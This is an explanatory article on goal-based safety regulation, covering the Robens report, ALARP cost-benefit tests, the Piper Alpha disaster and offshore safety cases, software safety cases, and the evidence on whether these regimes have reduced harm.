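# Goal-based safety regulation, from the Robens report and Piper Alpha to proposals for AI

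## What is goal-based regulation, and why did the Robens report call for it?

Goal-based safety regulation sets a result that a company must achieve and be able to show, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Lawyers and engineers also call it goal-setting, outcome-based or performance-based regulation. Prescriptive regulation, the older approach, states the specific measures a company must take. Britain rebuilt its workplace safety law around goals in 1974, on the advice of a committee under Lord Robens, and extended the approach to offshore oil and gas after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Nuclear sites and air traffic control work under versions of it, and researchers have proposed it for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

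*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a clifftop to explain how goal-based rules differ from prescriptive ones. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over it. The owner could do this by building a rail, planting a thick hedge or moving the path inland. The owner is the duty-holder, the person or company legally responsible for controlling a risk.

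The four engineers, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, had several complaints about prescriptive rules like the one requiring a rail. An owner who has fitted the rail has met the law in full, so if someone still falls, the fault lies with the rule, and responsibility shifts from the company to the regulators who wrote it. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they are a poor guide to new technology. They require whatever was best practice when they were written, and in time they can stop a company from adopting something better.

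This freedom makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can check a rail with a tape measure, but to check that an owner has prevented falls, the inspector needs an argument, evidence for it, and enough expertise to judge the argument. Penny and colleagues write that a supplier of air traffic software must both build a safe system and produce the evidence that convinces the regulator.

### Too much law

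Barbara Castle, the Labour employment secretary, appointed the Robens committee in May 1970, and it finished its report in June 1972. In Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, Lord Avebury told the House of Lords that the report's publication should signal the greatest revolution in workers' safety law since 1833. Lawyers still argue from the report. Payne (2018), for example, in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, sent a full copy to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry into wage theft.

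Work in Britain was killing about 1,000 people a year, injuring half a million and causing the loss of 23 million working days. The committee acknowledged that safety had improved over the long term, with the death rate in factories falling from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But deaths showed no clear trend within the 1960s, and reported accidents had risen steadily in the first half of the decade, so the committee suspected that the improvement had levelled off.

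The Robens report put much of the blame on the law itself. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments covered different trades and hazards. In England, seven inspectorates under five government departments enforced them, while about five million workers had no statutory protection. Regulations for making felt hats dated from 1902, and others governed a lead process that nobody used any more. Replacing old regulations was slow, because a new one under the main factory and office Acts took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen (Ashton 2022, *Why Robens?*).

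The tangle of laws could also delay practical decisions. When a firm was demolishing oil tanks at Dudgeons Wharf in London, the local factory inspector could not tell whether the site came under the Factories Act or the construction regulations, and referred the question to superiors. Two weeks later, before the question was settled, a tank exploded. The committee said the first question should have been who was best placed to advise, though it did not claim that the legal confusion caused the explosion.

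Evidence also suggested that most accidents did not involve breaking a specific rule. About four-fifths of the accidents reported under the Factories Act came from mundane causes such as lifting, falling and misusing hand tools, and the committee heard that perhaps one in six of these "common accidents" involved a breach of a specific regulation. (Ashton applies the figure to all reported accidents, but the committee applied it only to the common ones.) A 1966 survey of building sites provided stronger evidence. Factory inspectors watched 140 sites for six months, counted 270 reportable accidents and attributed 50 of them (19%) to clear breaches. They thought that more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

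The committee concluded more from these numbers than they support. They leave out accidents that machine guards prevented, so we would also expect a low share of breaches if the rules were working. They do show that more rules of the same sort would have prevented few of the remaining accidents.

The committee attributed the stalled progress to apathy, which it called "the most important single reason for accidents at work". Serious accidents are rare in any one person's working life, so experience alone does not teach caution. In the committee's view, people governed by a mass of detailed law also come to see safety as something that outsiders impose and inspectors enforce, and they stop looking for dangers themselves. More rules and more inspectors would therefore make the apathy worse. This causal claim is the weakest part of the report, because the committee never measured apathy but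 inferred it from two years of visits and from the submissions of 183 organisations and individuals.

The committee proposed "a more effectively self-regulating system" but denied that it wanted "a slacker approach". It wanted each company to make one director answerable for safety, write down its safety policy, consult its workers and look for hazards before they hurt anyone. The committee had visited a firm that did much of this and had an accident rate about one-fifth of its industry's. It also wanted the state to replace the statutes with a single Act of general principles under one national authority. Detail would go into codes of practice, which officials could revise more easily than regulations, and inspectors would spend less time on routine visits and more on serious problems. The committee accepted that these changes would loosen Parliament's direct control over the standards.

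### From report to statute

Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act in July 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees, and section 3 requires them to protect anyone else their work may endanger, in both cases "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ashton finds that these general duties followed the committee's outline almost unchanged. The committee had drawn them from the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured workers already sued their employers, and had to accept the qualifying phrase to get them into the statute.

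Approved codes of practice describe ways of complying with the duties. A company may depart from a code, but if a prosecutor shows this, the company must satisfy the court that it met its duty some other way. Inspectors can serve an improvement notice, which orders a company to put a breach right by a set date, or a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work. The threat of prosecution backs up both kinds of notice.

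The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, still describes it as law that sets out what duty-holders must achieve, but not how. HSE also lists exceptions. Some hazardous activities and substances are subject to specific legal requirements, and companies need the regulator's consent for certain high-risk activities. To get consent, they usually have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the operation is safe enough. British law after 1974 therefore sets general goals but keeps many prescriptive rules where the danger is greatest.

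### How low is "as low as reasonably practicable"?

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", but the courts had already done so in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil claim over the death of a miner. Lord Justice Asquith called it "a narrower term than 'physically possible'". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that this test for a criminal statute comes from an earlier personal-injury suit.

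Risk specialists call the resulting standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly out of proportion to the gain, so costs and benefits are not weighed equally. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases: £1 million is plainly too much to spend to spare five employees bruised knees, but plainly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

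Most decisions never reach arithmetic. Where recognised good practice exists, HSE expects companies to follow it or to show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well. Calculation comes in for complex plants and new technologies, where good practice runs out. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view for pipeline operators, puts the test as an inequality. A company may reject a measure if

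costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor,

where the disproportion factor is the number of times costs may exceed benefits before the excess counts as gross.

In an illustrative case, a new shut-off valve would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over the life of a plant. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is 0.2 × £2 million = £400,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must fit the valve unless it costs more than 10 × £400,000 = £4 million.

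HSE's current guidance, *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, which raises the ceiling to about £4.5 million. The factor of 10 is less certain because HSE has no formula for it, only rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, published by the nuclear regulator ONR in October 2025, repeats these figures and traces them to evidence that HSE's former head, John Locke, gave at the Sizewell B power station inquiry. So 10 fits a plant that puts its neighbours at high risk. If the valve protected only workers, a factor of 3 would lower the ceiling to about £1.4 million.

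| Who is at risk | Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend to save 0.2 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | £0.9 million |
| Workers | up to 3 | £1.4 million |
| Public, high risk | 10 | £4.5 million |

*Illustrative ceilings at £2,264,000 a death, before discounting.*

HSE also discounts future safety benefits at an effective 1.5% a year. If the 0.2 deaths are spread evenly over 40 years, the £4.5 million falls to about £3.4 million.

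The least certain number is the 0.2. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for major-hazard inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, acknowledged that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold error would move the ceiling from £4.5 million to £450,000 or £45 million, and no choice of disproportion factor corrects for it. This is a good reason for the rule that a cost-benefit analysis can never be the sole argument for leaving a measure out. The guidance may change, because HSE (2025) is reviewing the ALARP guidelines that its inspectors have used since 2001.

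### Blame and enforcement

Trade unions disliked much of this from the start. In its evidence, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) would not accept replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and warned that standards would fall if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up the philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety."

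In *Accidents and Apathy*, Sirrs collects scholars' later criticisms of the Robens report. Patrick Kinnersly called the committee's belief that employers and workers share an interest in safety a dangerous myth. Arthur McIvor sees the committee's talk of apathy as a way of blaming the victim. Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that self-regulation gave later governments a blueprint for deregulation, because the model fails once budget cuts leave the regulator unable to enforce the law.

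The report's text mostly clears the committee of blaming workers for accidents. The committee wrote that "employers must first look to their own attitudes", that directors set the pattern, and that a line of responsibility should run up to a named individual at the top. Sirrs concludes that it held management at least as culpable as workers. Robens is harder to defend. In a 1970 book quoted by Ashton, he wrote that "very often the incapacitated man is responsible for his own personal tragedy". He had also chaired the National Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. The inquiry into the disaster strongly criticised him.

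The complaint about enforcement is stronger. Sirrs judged from the committee's papers that it "quickly dismissed" the TUC's case for more factory inspectors and heavier court fines, and that it relied heavily on the views of its sponsoring department and the Factory Inspectorate, which had long preferred persuasion to prosecution. The passages that Payne selected for the Queensland inquiry show that the committee wanted prosecution only for "flagrant, wilful or reckless" offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury. It recognised that existing penalties were too small to trouble large firms, and it recommended higher maximum fines. But a duty that leaves the means open depends on someone able to challenge the duty-holder's judgement, and the committee did not recommend how many inspectors that would take. The TUC nevertheless joined the employers' confederation in urging ministers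 to legislate quickly, and in 1977 recognised unions won the right to appoint safety representatives, a measure the committee had thought too rigid.

### Means and ends

The terms "goal-based" and "prescriptive" are less precise than the clifftop example suggests. A legal limit on the radiation dose a worker may receive is a goal by Penny and colleagues' definition, because it leaves the means open. ONR, however, classes it as prescriptive, because it sets a number where a goal-based duty would apply a test of reasonableness.

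In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine tried to clear this up in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. It found that people used "prescriptive" and "performance-based" so inconsistently that the labels obscured the choices regulators face. The committee instead classified rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one narrow part of the problem ("micro") or the whole of it ("macro"). This scheme gives four possible rules for the clifftop.

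| | Requires a means | Requires an end |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow (micro)** | Install a rail one metre high | Install a barrier that withstands a stated force |
| **Broad (macro)** | Study how people might fall, write a plan to prevent it and audit the plan | Prevent people from falling |

The dose limit is a narrow end, and the general duties of the 1974 Act are broad ends. But much of what an inspector can examine before anyone gets hurt is a broad means, including the written safety policy, the recorded risk assessment and the safety case. A lot of law labelled "performance-based" likewise requires a management process without anyone measuring the outcome. Regulators can hardly do otherwise when disasters are rare, because a plant with a one-in-100 chance of exploding each year and a plant with a one-in-10,000 chance will most likely both report no explosions this year and next.

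## What must a company show under a safety-case regime?

An oil company may not run a platform in British waters until HSE has accepted its safety case. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, recommended this rule in 1990. The rule came late to the North Sea, where the old style of regulation had continued after the reforms of 1974.

### Rules for the North Sea

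Parliament had given the offshore industry its own prescriptive system just before the Robens committee reported. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces it to December 1965, when the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 men died. The government then controlled offshore safety only through each company's licence. The minister had told companies to follow an industry code, but revoking the licence was the only penalty for ignoring it. The inquiry into the sinking asked for detailed statutory rules, and an Act of 1971 provided for them.

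Officials issued eleven sets of regulations between 1972 and 1980. The rules on well control came last, when some of the largest fields had been producing for four or five years. In 1977 the government extended the general duties of the 1974 Act offshore but kept the detailed regulations, and left the Department of Energy to enforce both.

The same department licensed exploration and production, so it had an interest in keeping the oil flowing. A committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed this arrangement in 1980 and kept it, although two dissenting members warned of "shared values" between the regulator and the industry. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, later told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence that the department had put production before safety (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen found that its inspections were poor.

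### The night of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha was an offshore platform north-east of Aberdeen, run by the American company Occidental. It separated a flammable liquid called condensate from its gas, and one of two pumps pushed the liquid into the oil pipeline to shore. On 6 July pump A was out of use for maintenance. Fitters had also removed its relief valve, which protects the pump from excess pressure, and covered the opening with a metal plate. They had not refitted the valve when their shift ended.

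The repair of pump A and the work on its valve each had a permit to work, a form that authorises maintenance and is meant to keep everyone else from using the equipment. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of Cullen's findings, records that the two permits did not refer to each other and that nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover. At about 21.45 pump B stopped. The night shift knew that pump A was awaiting repair, but probably did not know that its valve was missing. They might not have found out even if they had checked the safety office, because staff there filed suspended permits by trade, not by location.

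Most of the physical evidence sank, so the inquiry had to rely on witnesses. It concluded that the crew had most likely started pump A and that condensate had leaked past the plate. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, estimate that as little as 30 kg leaked. The condensate exploded at about 22.00, broke an oil pipe and started a fire. The fire pumps did not start because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers from the water intakes, and smoke and flames kept anyone from reaching them. Even if the pumps had started, they might have achieved little, because tests in May had found about half the sprinkler heads in one of the worst-hit modules blocked.

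Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil into the export line they shared with Piper. A valve on Piper had apparently failed to close tightly, so their oil flowed back and fed the fire. Their managers assumed that Piper's crew would tell them if they needed to stop, but the explosion had cut the platform's communications. Tartan began shutting off its oil at about 22.40 and Claymore at about 23.00.

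The burning oil burst the first of the gas pipelines at about 22.20, and Macleod and Richardson think the platform was doomed from that moment. They judge that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time. On that timeline, the managers had about twenty minutes to act, and they had heard nothing from Piper.

Of the 226 people on Piper Alpha, 165 died, and so did two men from a rescue boat. At least 81 died in the accommodation block, where they had gathered as their training required and waited for instructions that never came.

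Occidental had earlier warnings. A rigger had died on Piper in September 1987 in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in permits and handovers. Around the same time, an engineering report warned that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate the platform, but managers thought such a fire unlikely. They also took the lack of complaints about the permit system as a sign that it worked.

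Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988 but did not find the faults that the inquiry later uncovered. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. Wakeham did not confirm those figures, but replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980.

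More inspectors might not have been enough. Vielvoye (1990) quotes Cullen's doubt that this type of inspection could ever effectively assess how a company manages safety. An inspector who samples equipment may well find a corroded pipe, but is less likely to notice that two permits for the same pump are kept in different places.

### What the operator has to demonstrate

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on the day it published the report, 12 November 1990. HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991 with about 100 staff. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, HSE's offshore chief, Barrell, set out a plan for about 400 by 1994. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 took effect in May 1993 and gave operators of existing installations until that November to submit their safety cases.

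The operator begins by identifying every hazard that could cause a major accident. These include fires, explosions, ship collisions, helicopter crashes and diving accidents (Allison, 1995, *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*). On a platform like Piper, one hazard would be the rupture of a gas riser, the part of a pipeline that runs from the seabed up to the deck.

The operator then estimates how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do. For the most serious hazards, the operator usually needs a quantified risk assessment, which calculates how often to expect an accident and how many people it would kill. If analysts expect a riser fire once in 5,000 years and think it would kill 40 people, the expected loss is 40 ÷ 5,000 = 0.008 deaths a year, or 0.2 deaths over 25 years.

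In the ALARP test, the benefit of a valve that would remove the riser risk completely is the prevention of those 0.2 deaths. Barrell warned against using the numbers mechanically or as a substitute for engineering judgement. Some managers HSE surveyed also doubted how far they could rely on the results.

Cullen let operators choose how to control even the hazard that destroyed Piper. He asked them to show that they had made adequate provision against the dangers of risers and pipelines. According to Vielvoye, the industry had at one stage expected him to require seabed isolation valves on most pipelines. Operators also needed a procedure for shutting down production when a connected platform had an emergency.

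Some rules stayed prescriptive, such as the government's 1989 order that operators fit emergency shutdown valves in specified places. In his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996) explained that the law should prescribe a detailed measure where the regulator believes it is the only acceptable way to reach the goal. Otherwise, new regulations set goals, such as taking "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion. Allison, who succeeded Barrell, estimated that the new regulations would remove more than 80% of the earlier prescriptive law.

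The operator must also plan for the failure of its precautions. The safety case must describe a temporary refuge where people can survive while managers assess an emergency, and a way to evacuate the installation. A small platform with few people on it does not need the same refuge as a large one, but HSE did not accept that every standard was negotiable.

Barrell called the safety management system the heart of the case. It comprises the organisation, procedures and audits by which the company controls its risks, including the permits to work. The operator must show that the system is adequate and that people outside the line of management will audit it. A competent audit of Piper could have found that supervisors often left permits on a desk in the control room, although the procedure required them to hand them over in person.

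In his lecture, Cullen distinguished rules that are "prescriptive in process" from those that are prescriptive in outcome. The safety-case regulations are largely the first kind. They specify which analysis a company must do and what it must demonstrate, but mostly let it choose its equipment and procedures.

### Objections and acceptances

Chemical plants on land had been submitting safety reports since 1984, but the regulator did not formally accept them. An offshore operator cannot run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then not rule on it. He added that people on an isolated platform need more assurance because they are exceptionally vulnerable if an accident escalates.

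Operators submitted 216 cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1993, and HSE had two years to assess them. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the procedure. Inspectors usually raised a concern informally and then put it in writing as an "Issue Note". A Level 1 note meant HSE could not accept the case until the company resolved the matter, while a Level 2 note meant the matter might prevent acceptance.

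By the end of March 1995, inspectors had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, of which 43 remained unresolved. In a limited sample, about 45% of notes concerned engineering and 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment. Only 15% concerned management systems, although management failures had contributed heavily to the Piper Alpha disaster.

About one in ten notes in the sample led to a tangible improvement in equipment or management. The others produced a clearer argument or more information. Some improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the routes to its lifeboats from heat. The major changes HSE listed cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. HSE argued that the prospect of scrutiny also made companies fix problems before they submitted a case. That is plausible, but HSE admitted it could not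 easily measure the effect.

Baily (1996) reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that, in the final count, HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by 30 November 1995 and refused none. The lack of refusals does not prove that the inspectors were lenient, because HSE's policy was to let a company answer an objection before rejecting its case. One rig owner withdrew from the process after failing to show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, and stopped offering that rig for work in Britain.

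The timing is more troubling. HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 existing installations by March 1995 but had accepted only 89 by then. It accepted the other 136 in the next eight months, or 17 a month. The faster pace was partly reasonable, because each operator had first submitted an "exemplar" case that settled questions common to its other installations. HSE had also simplified its assessments. But operators could not finish all the necessary improvements before the deadline, so HSE accepted many cases based on a promised programme of work. For those installations, acceptance meant that HSE found the plan adequate, and inspectors still had to check that the company carried it out.

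### Living with the case

An operator writes many of its own rules in its safety case. Once HSE accepts the case, the operator commits an offence if it fails to follow the procedures in it. Cullen called this arrangement "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

Baily, an HSE inspector, saw how easily practice could drift from the safety case. Project teams on land had written most of the cases with the help of consultants, who left once HSE had accepted the documents. Offshore workers often found the cases hard to relate to their daily jobs. HSE had already used its enforcement powers against one operator that had not passed on hazard information as it had promised in its case. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's evaluation, more than one in five thought that HSE was responsible for producing the safety cases, although the system was intended to make companies take responsibility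 for their own risks.

The 1992 Regulations required operators to revise their safety case whenever necessary and to get HSE's acceptance for any material change. Operators had to resubmit the whole case every three years and could not continue operating until HSE accepted it. Companies complained about the paperwork, and HSE found that each round of resubmissions brought less benefit. New regulations in 2005 replaced resubmission with a "thorough review" by the operator every five years, although material changes still needed acceptance. They also required the case to summarise how the company had consulted its workers. In its guidance, HSE told managers to take charge of risk assessment themselves and to reserve full quantified assessment for complex, high-risk problems.

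In 2015 Britain replaced these rules for most offshore waters to implement a European directive. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains that the new regime also aims to protect the marine environment and coastal economies from pollution. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, companies must have a corporate policy on preventing major accidents that sets out their officers' responsibility for making it work. The 2005 Regulations still apply to internal waters such as estuaries and sea lochs.

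Operators must still review the case every five years. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* tells them to send a summary within 28 days of finishing a review, and explains that HSE can order one if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation. The interval was three years in 1992, but the larger change is that operators no longer have to win acceptance again each time. An accepted case now lasts for the life of the installation. Unless something material changes, the company does the routine checking, and HSE may see only a summary.

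### Defence equipment and air traffic software

Military procurement also moved from prescribed methods to goals. Defence Standard 00-56 contains the safety requirements that the Ministry of Defence puts into contracts for equipment. Its early issues, in 1991 and 1996, specified in some detail how contractors should analyse hazards and classify risks. A companion standard, 00-55, required mathematical methods for the most critical software. Issue 3 of 00-56 adopted a goal-based approach in December 2004, and Issue 4 developed it in June 2007. Contractors now had to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that the system was safe for a given use in a given setting, but they could propose their own methods.

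Issue 8, published in 2023, changed every "should" in the standard to "shall". In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so contractors can no longer treat parts of the text as advice. A goal-based standard can be strict about what a contractor must demonstrate and still let the contractor choose how to engineer the system.

The Civil Aviation Authority's rules for air traffic software, known as SW01, illustrate what such a demonstration includes. Penny and colleagues describe the overall goal as software whose risks are tolerable. To support this goal, the supplier must show that the safety requirements are right, that the software meets them, that each requirement can be traced through to the finished program, that other functions cannot interfere with the safety functions, and that all the evidence relates to the version going into service.

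Each of these claims needs an argument and two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence is about how the software behaves, and backing evidence gives reasons to trust the direct evidence. A simplified case for a radar display might run as follows.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The display shows a new aircraft position within two seconds, even in the heaviest traffic |
| Argument | The tests and the timing analysis cover the heaviest load that the system will meet |
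| Direct evidence | Measured delays under that load, and a calculation of the longest possible delay |
| Backing evidence | Records showing that the testers were competent, their clocks were accurate and they tested the right version |

*An illustrative example of the SW01 structure.*

The backing evidence matters because good test results can be worthless. For example, testers might accurately measure last month's version of the program when controllers will use a newer one.

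Suppliers can draw direct evidence from tests, from experience in service or from analysis of the design. Testing seems the most convincing of these, but it cannot establish very low failure rates in a practical time. Suppose a program fails at random at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the supplier needs a failure-free run so long that a program with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

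e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

For a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, t is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years on one machine.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the 34 years to about 54. The supplier could instead run 34 machines for one year, but only if they face realistic and independent conditions. If engineers change the program during the test, they must also justify counting the earlier hours. The last row is close to what aviation regulators expect for failures that would destroy an airliner. No supplier can run enough tests to demonstrate that figure, so the case for such software has to rest mostly on analysis of the design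 and on evidence about how engineers built it.

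## Has goal-based regulation made industries safer?

There has been no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in British waters since safety cases became compulsory in 1993. This is limited evidence that the approach works, because the industry had only one such disaster in its first 25 years or so. If such disasters had continued at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of having none in the next 33 years would be e^(−33/25), or about 27%. To find out whether the approach works, researchers have to study something more common than disasters, such as leaks, risk estimates or the opinions of people who work under the rules.

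### Calculated deaths

For its 1995 evaluation, HSE picked 13 installations whose safety cases gave enough figures to compare the risk before and after the planned improvements. The operators had calculated each worker's yearly chance of dying. HSE multiplied this by the number of people who worked there, including the crew on leave. On one steel platform from 1978, with two crews of 155, the chance was 3.9 in 1,000, so the expected number of deaths was 0.0039 × 310 ≈ 1.2 a year. The planned improvements would cut that number to about 0.26.

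Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 to 1.19 a year. Three first-generation platforms, including the one from 1978, accounted for 82% of the fall. One small platform, which usually had nobody on board, showed no improvement.

These figures are forecasts based on the operators' own calculations, and the starting figure looks high. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce. If everyone offshore had faced the same average risk as these workers, the industry would have expected about 50 deaths a year, or a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the operators had overestimated the risk. HSE argued that many such errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable for the percentage reduction, but if the operators overestimated the initial risk, the estimated number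 of lives saved is still too high.

HSE gave its regulations only part of the credit. Operators were already rebuilding the old platforms, partly for commercial reasons, and automation was reducing the number of people at risk. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. One respondent called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence". The distinction between the regulations and the report is partly artificial, because the regulations carried out Cullen's recommendations and some companies had acted early because they expected the regulations.

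The researchers estimated that companies would spend £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. HSE had also forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, but only £1.1 billion of that came from a lower risk of catastrophe. The rest was expected to come from better management and fewer everyday accidents. By 1995 companies could quantify very little of it, although all of them said the benefits were considerable.

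Workers also viewed safety cases positively. In the survey of 1,102 people, 72% said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that companies were managing the risks, and fewer than 1% said they were less confident. But one in five respondents thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, so it is unclear what the workers were confident in.

### Counting leaks

Hydrocarbon releases, or escapes of oil and gas, are a better test because they are real events and there are thousands of them. The Piper Alpha disaster began with one. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, analysed British offshore releases from 1995 to 2011 with a model of the form

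ln(expected releases) = a + b × year + c × (location, water depth, type, age) + ln(number of installations).

The last term turns the count into a rate per installation. The quantity e^b is the rate ratio, or how much the rate changes from one year to the next when the other characteristics stay the same. The economists estimated it at 0.968, a fall of 3.2% a year. Compounded from 1995 to 2011, that makes the rate about 40% lower. (The paper also gives a figure of 21% for the whole period, but this seems to misread a fall of 0.21 releases a year as a percentage.)

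The result depends on whether the model includes the price of oil. Companies may cut maintenance when the price is low and push production when it is high, so price could affect leaks whatever the regulator does. Adding price moves the rate ratio to 0.992 (standard error 0.017), and the fall in leaks is no longer statistically significant. The same happens in a negative binomial model, which allows for more scatter in the counts and suits these data better.

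| Model | Yearly change, ignoring the oil price | Yearly change, allowing for the oil price |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | −3.2% (−5% to −2%) | −0.8% (−4% to +3%) |
| Negative binomial | −3.6% (−6% to −1%) | −5.1% (−11% to +1%) |

*Approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Acheampong and colleagues report.*

The fall is no longer statistically significant in either model. It nearly disappears in the Poisson model, while in the negative binomial model it becomes steeper but less certain. The oil price rose for much of the period, so its effect is hard to separate from the trend over time. The data are therefore compatible with no underlying improvement, and also with a larger one than the headline figure.

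The timing also makes it hard to credit safety cases with the fall, because they had been compulsory since 1993. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, the rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then fell to about 40% below it by 2008. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with the decline in the raw counts. HSE's inspectors had been targeting releases since 2000 and began a large programme on maintenance soon afterwards, so these campaigns explain a fall after 2004 at least as well as safety cases do.

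The most serious leaks fell the most, from about 19 a year in the late 1990s to about 4 in 2011/12. But the study has no data from before the new regime and no comparison group, so even with a firm trend, we could not know what would have happened under the old rules.

### Asking the people involved

The 2015 regulations required the government to review them by July 2020. Burger (2019) assembled the evidence for HSE in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*. In online surveys, 20 of 21 respondents from the industry, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. On that basis, Burger judged that the regime was still "fit for purpose".

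One of the review's questions was whether the risks had fallen. To answer it, Burger asked people who write, use and enforce safety cases what they thought of them. The review was much more exact about costs, and found that moving to the new rules had cost companies about £43 million, compared with a forecast of £66 million.

Only 6 of the 21 respondents from industry thought that the 2015 changes had further enhanced safety and environmental protection, while 8 disagreed. Some complained that safety cases now ran to more than 1,000 pages, which put workers off reading them. This willingness to criticize makes the respondents' support for the general approach more credible, but they had no experience of an alternative in the same waters at the same time.

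### Across the Atlantic

Comparing countries is one way to try to solve that problem. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The US presidential commission on the disaster reported in 2011 that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. In those years, the United States relied mainly on detailed prescriptive rules.

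Regulation is only one possible explanation for a gap that large. Most of these deaths came from ordinary accidents, which are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. The work also differs. The Gulf has many small, simple platforms in shallow water, while large installations are more typical of the North Sea. Countries also count and report accidents differently. The commission noticed that the United States reported the most deaths among its peers but the fewest injuries, which suggests that companies were failing to report injuries. Europe also has more than one regime. Paterson points out that when the European Parliament called for safer drilling in October 2010, the only member state it named was the United Kingdom, whose figures for deaths and serious injuries it criticised.

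In the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), the National Academies committee that had classified rules by means and ends did not try to rank the two systems, because this was outside its remit and catastrophes were too rare for a practical comparison. The committee found only one study that could support a causal claim about the effect of rules requiring companies to plan and manage their own risks. In that study, Lori Bennear (2007) compared toxic emissions from more than 30,000 American factories in states with and without pollution-prevention rules of this kind. Factories in states with the rules cut emissions by about 30% compared with the others, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after six years.

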